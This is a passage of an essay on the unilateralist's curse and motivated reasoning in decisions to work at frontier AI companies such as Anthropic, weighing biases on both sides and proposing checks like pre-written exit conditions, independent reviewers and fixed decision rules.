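*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* raises a historical objection, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much progress has come from people who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, though most others with access to them would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse was a useful corrective. Their reply is most convincing for irreversible acts, since a few such disasters could outweigh many successes.

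### Which decisions fit the model

The unilateralist's curse applies best to publishing a method that makes AI more capable, because one person can do it and nobody can take the method back. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could produce an enormously powerful explosion. At first he resolved to tell no one, and other physicists may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind and told colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project.

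Founding a frontier company fits the model fairly well, since several people may be able to raise the money and none of them needs the others' permission. But the model assumes that the act is equally good or bad whoever does it, while Anthropic's defenders think its founding was good because its founders were unusually careful. The model also understates the problem, because people who decided years ago that building such systems was a bad idea may never have gained the skills or contacts to found a company. Even a vote among everyone able to found one would leave them out.

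Taking a job doesn't fit this model well, because one employee doesn't decide for everyone whether scaling happens. If three out of ten people accept jobs, the result is the effect of three people's work. Even so, the people who accept will tend to be those who overestimate the benefit. In the example above, the 31% of agents who would act have an average estimate of about +1.3, although the true value is −1. An employee could be unselfish and free of motivated reasoning and still have taken the job because they happened to overestimate its benefit.

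The curse works in reverse when one party can block something good. Suppose an agreement to slow down is truly worth +1 but needs all of ten companies to accept it, and their estimates have the same standard deviation of 2. Each company has a 31% chance of wrongly rejecting it, so the chance that at least one does is again 97.5%. A company that is the only one refusing therefore has good reason to doubt its own judgement.

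### Biases in favour of staying out

People outside the companies have motives too. Someone who turned down a very well-paid job has a strong motive to believe that taking it would have been wrong. Others may care more about avoiding complicity than about what happens to everyone else. They may notice this bias and approve of it because it feels moral.

Communities that expect disaster can put as much pressure on their members as a company does. A researcher whose friends think frontier companies are immoral might lose those friends by joining one. Someone known for predicting catastrophe may find it embarrassing to become more hopeful, and an organisation that raises money to prevent catastrophe has a financial interest in the danger seeming large. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community were once too cautious about safety work that might speed up AI. Bengio asks people on both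 sides, himself included, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

People are therefore likely to err toward the answer that suits them. That answer is yes for most people who have an offer from a frontier company, or several years of shares and friendships there, and probably no for someone whose income and friends come from a movement against these companies. The two groups shouldn't adjust their estimates in the same direction.

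### Ways to correct the estimate

People can start by making the calculation before they know what they stand to gain. Saccardo and Serra-Garcia (2023), in *Enabling or Limiting Cognitive Flexibility?*, ran experiments with 9,323 people acting as advisers. Each adviser saw some evidence about the quality of one of two products, learned which recommendation would earn them a 15-cent commission, and then recommended a product to a client. When the evidence and the commission favored different products, advisers who saw the evidence first gave more honest advice than those who learned about the commission first.

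But many advisers didn't want that protection. When they had to pay to choose the order, 30% paid to see the evidence first and 41% paid to see the commission first. Someone considering a job at a frontier AI company could write down an estimate of the job's effects before discussing salary, though the people who most need to do this may be the least willing.

Employees can guard against a gradual change in their standards by writing down in advance what would make them leave. One Anthropic employee has published some of their conditions, including the company becoming bad for the world overall, a serious or deliberate violation of its responsible scaling policy, and a loss of trust in its leaders' integrity. The employee also promised not to count pay or pledged donations as reasons to stay.

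A critic asked why Anthropic's 2026 revision of that policy hadn't met the second condition. A company that can rewrite a commitment before breaking it may never technically violate it. An employee could avoid this problem by quoting the commitment as it stood when they joined, and by giving the list to a friend who will ask about it. Conditions such as "bad for the world overall" are also necessary, but they leave the decision to the employee's own judgement, which may have become biased.

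An outside reviewer can check the inputs to an estimate without sharing its author's stake in the answer, preferably seeing the evidence before hearing the conclusion. But outsiders also lean towards whoever hires them, as the experiment on auditors showed. A person who picks a sympathetic friend will learn little, and a more independent reviewer may not have access to confidential information. One proposal for Anthropic is to have a safety researcher report directly to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which would employ the researcher and not pay them in shares. *Mitigating the Influence of Motivated Reasoning on Auditor Judgment* (Zhou, 2018) notes that evidence on how to reduce motivated reasoning is limited even for auditors, whose profession has worried about independence for decades.

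Giving up shares removes one incentive completely, but it also gives up whatever good the money could have done. Pledging them to charity leaves more of the incentive in place than it appears to. The employee who defended holding shares had pledged half of them, and acknowledged that wanting the donations to be large was still a source of bias. A colleague wrote that Anthropic would match early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. For those employees, each extra dollar on the share price adds four dollars to charity per matched share, so even a generous person has a reason to want the company to grow.

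Informed people who turned down similar jobs are a useful check on one's own estimate, because they aren't in the office to share their views. Suppose someone values a job at +3, and two equally well-informed people who declined it each valued it at −2. The average is about −0.3, so the job no longer looks worthwhile. Equal weights would be wrong if the insider had much better information or if the other two had copied each other.

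Someone who doesn't trust their own calculations can, as a last resort, follow a simple rule. They might refuse all capability work, or follow 80,000 Hours in avoiding seriously harmful jobs even when the estimated benefits outweigh the harm. They might also accept a job only if its estimated benefit is at least three times its harm. In the example of the four shaded inputs, the person overstated the ratio of benefit to harm by a factor of 2.4, and would have declined the job under this last rule.

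A rule like this will sometimes exclude a job that would reduce the risk. The person also chooses the rule and can pick a convenient one, so it is better to settle on it before a job is offered.
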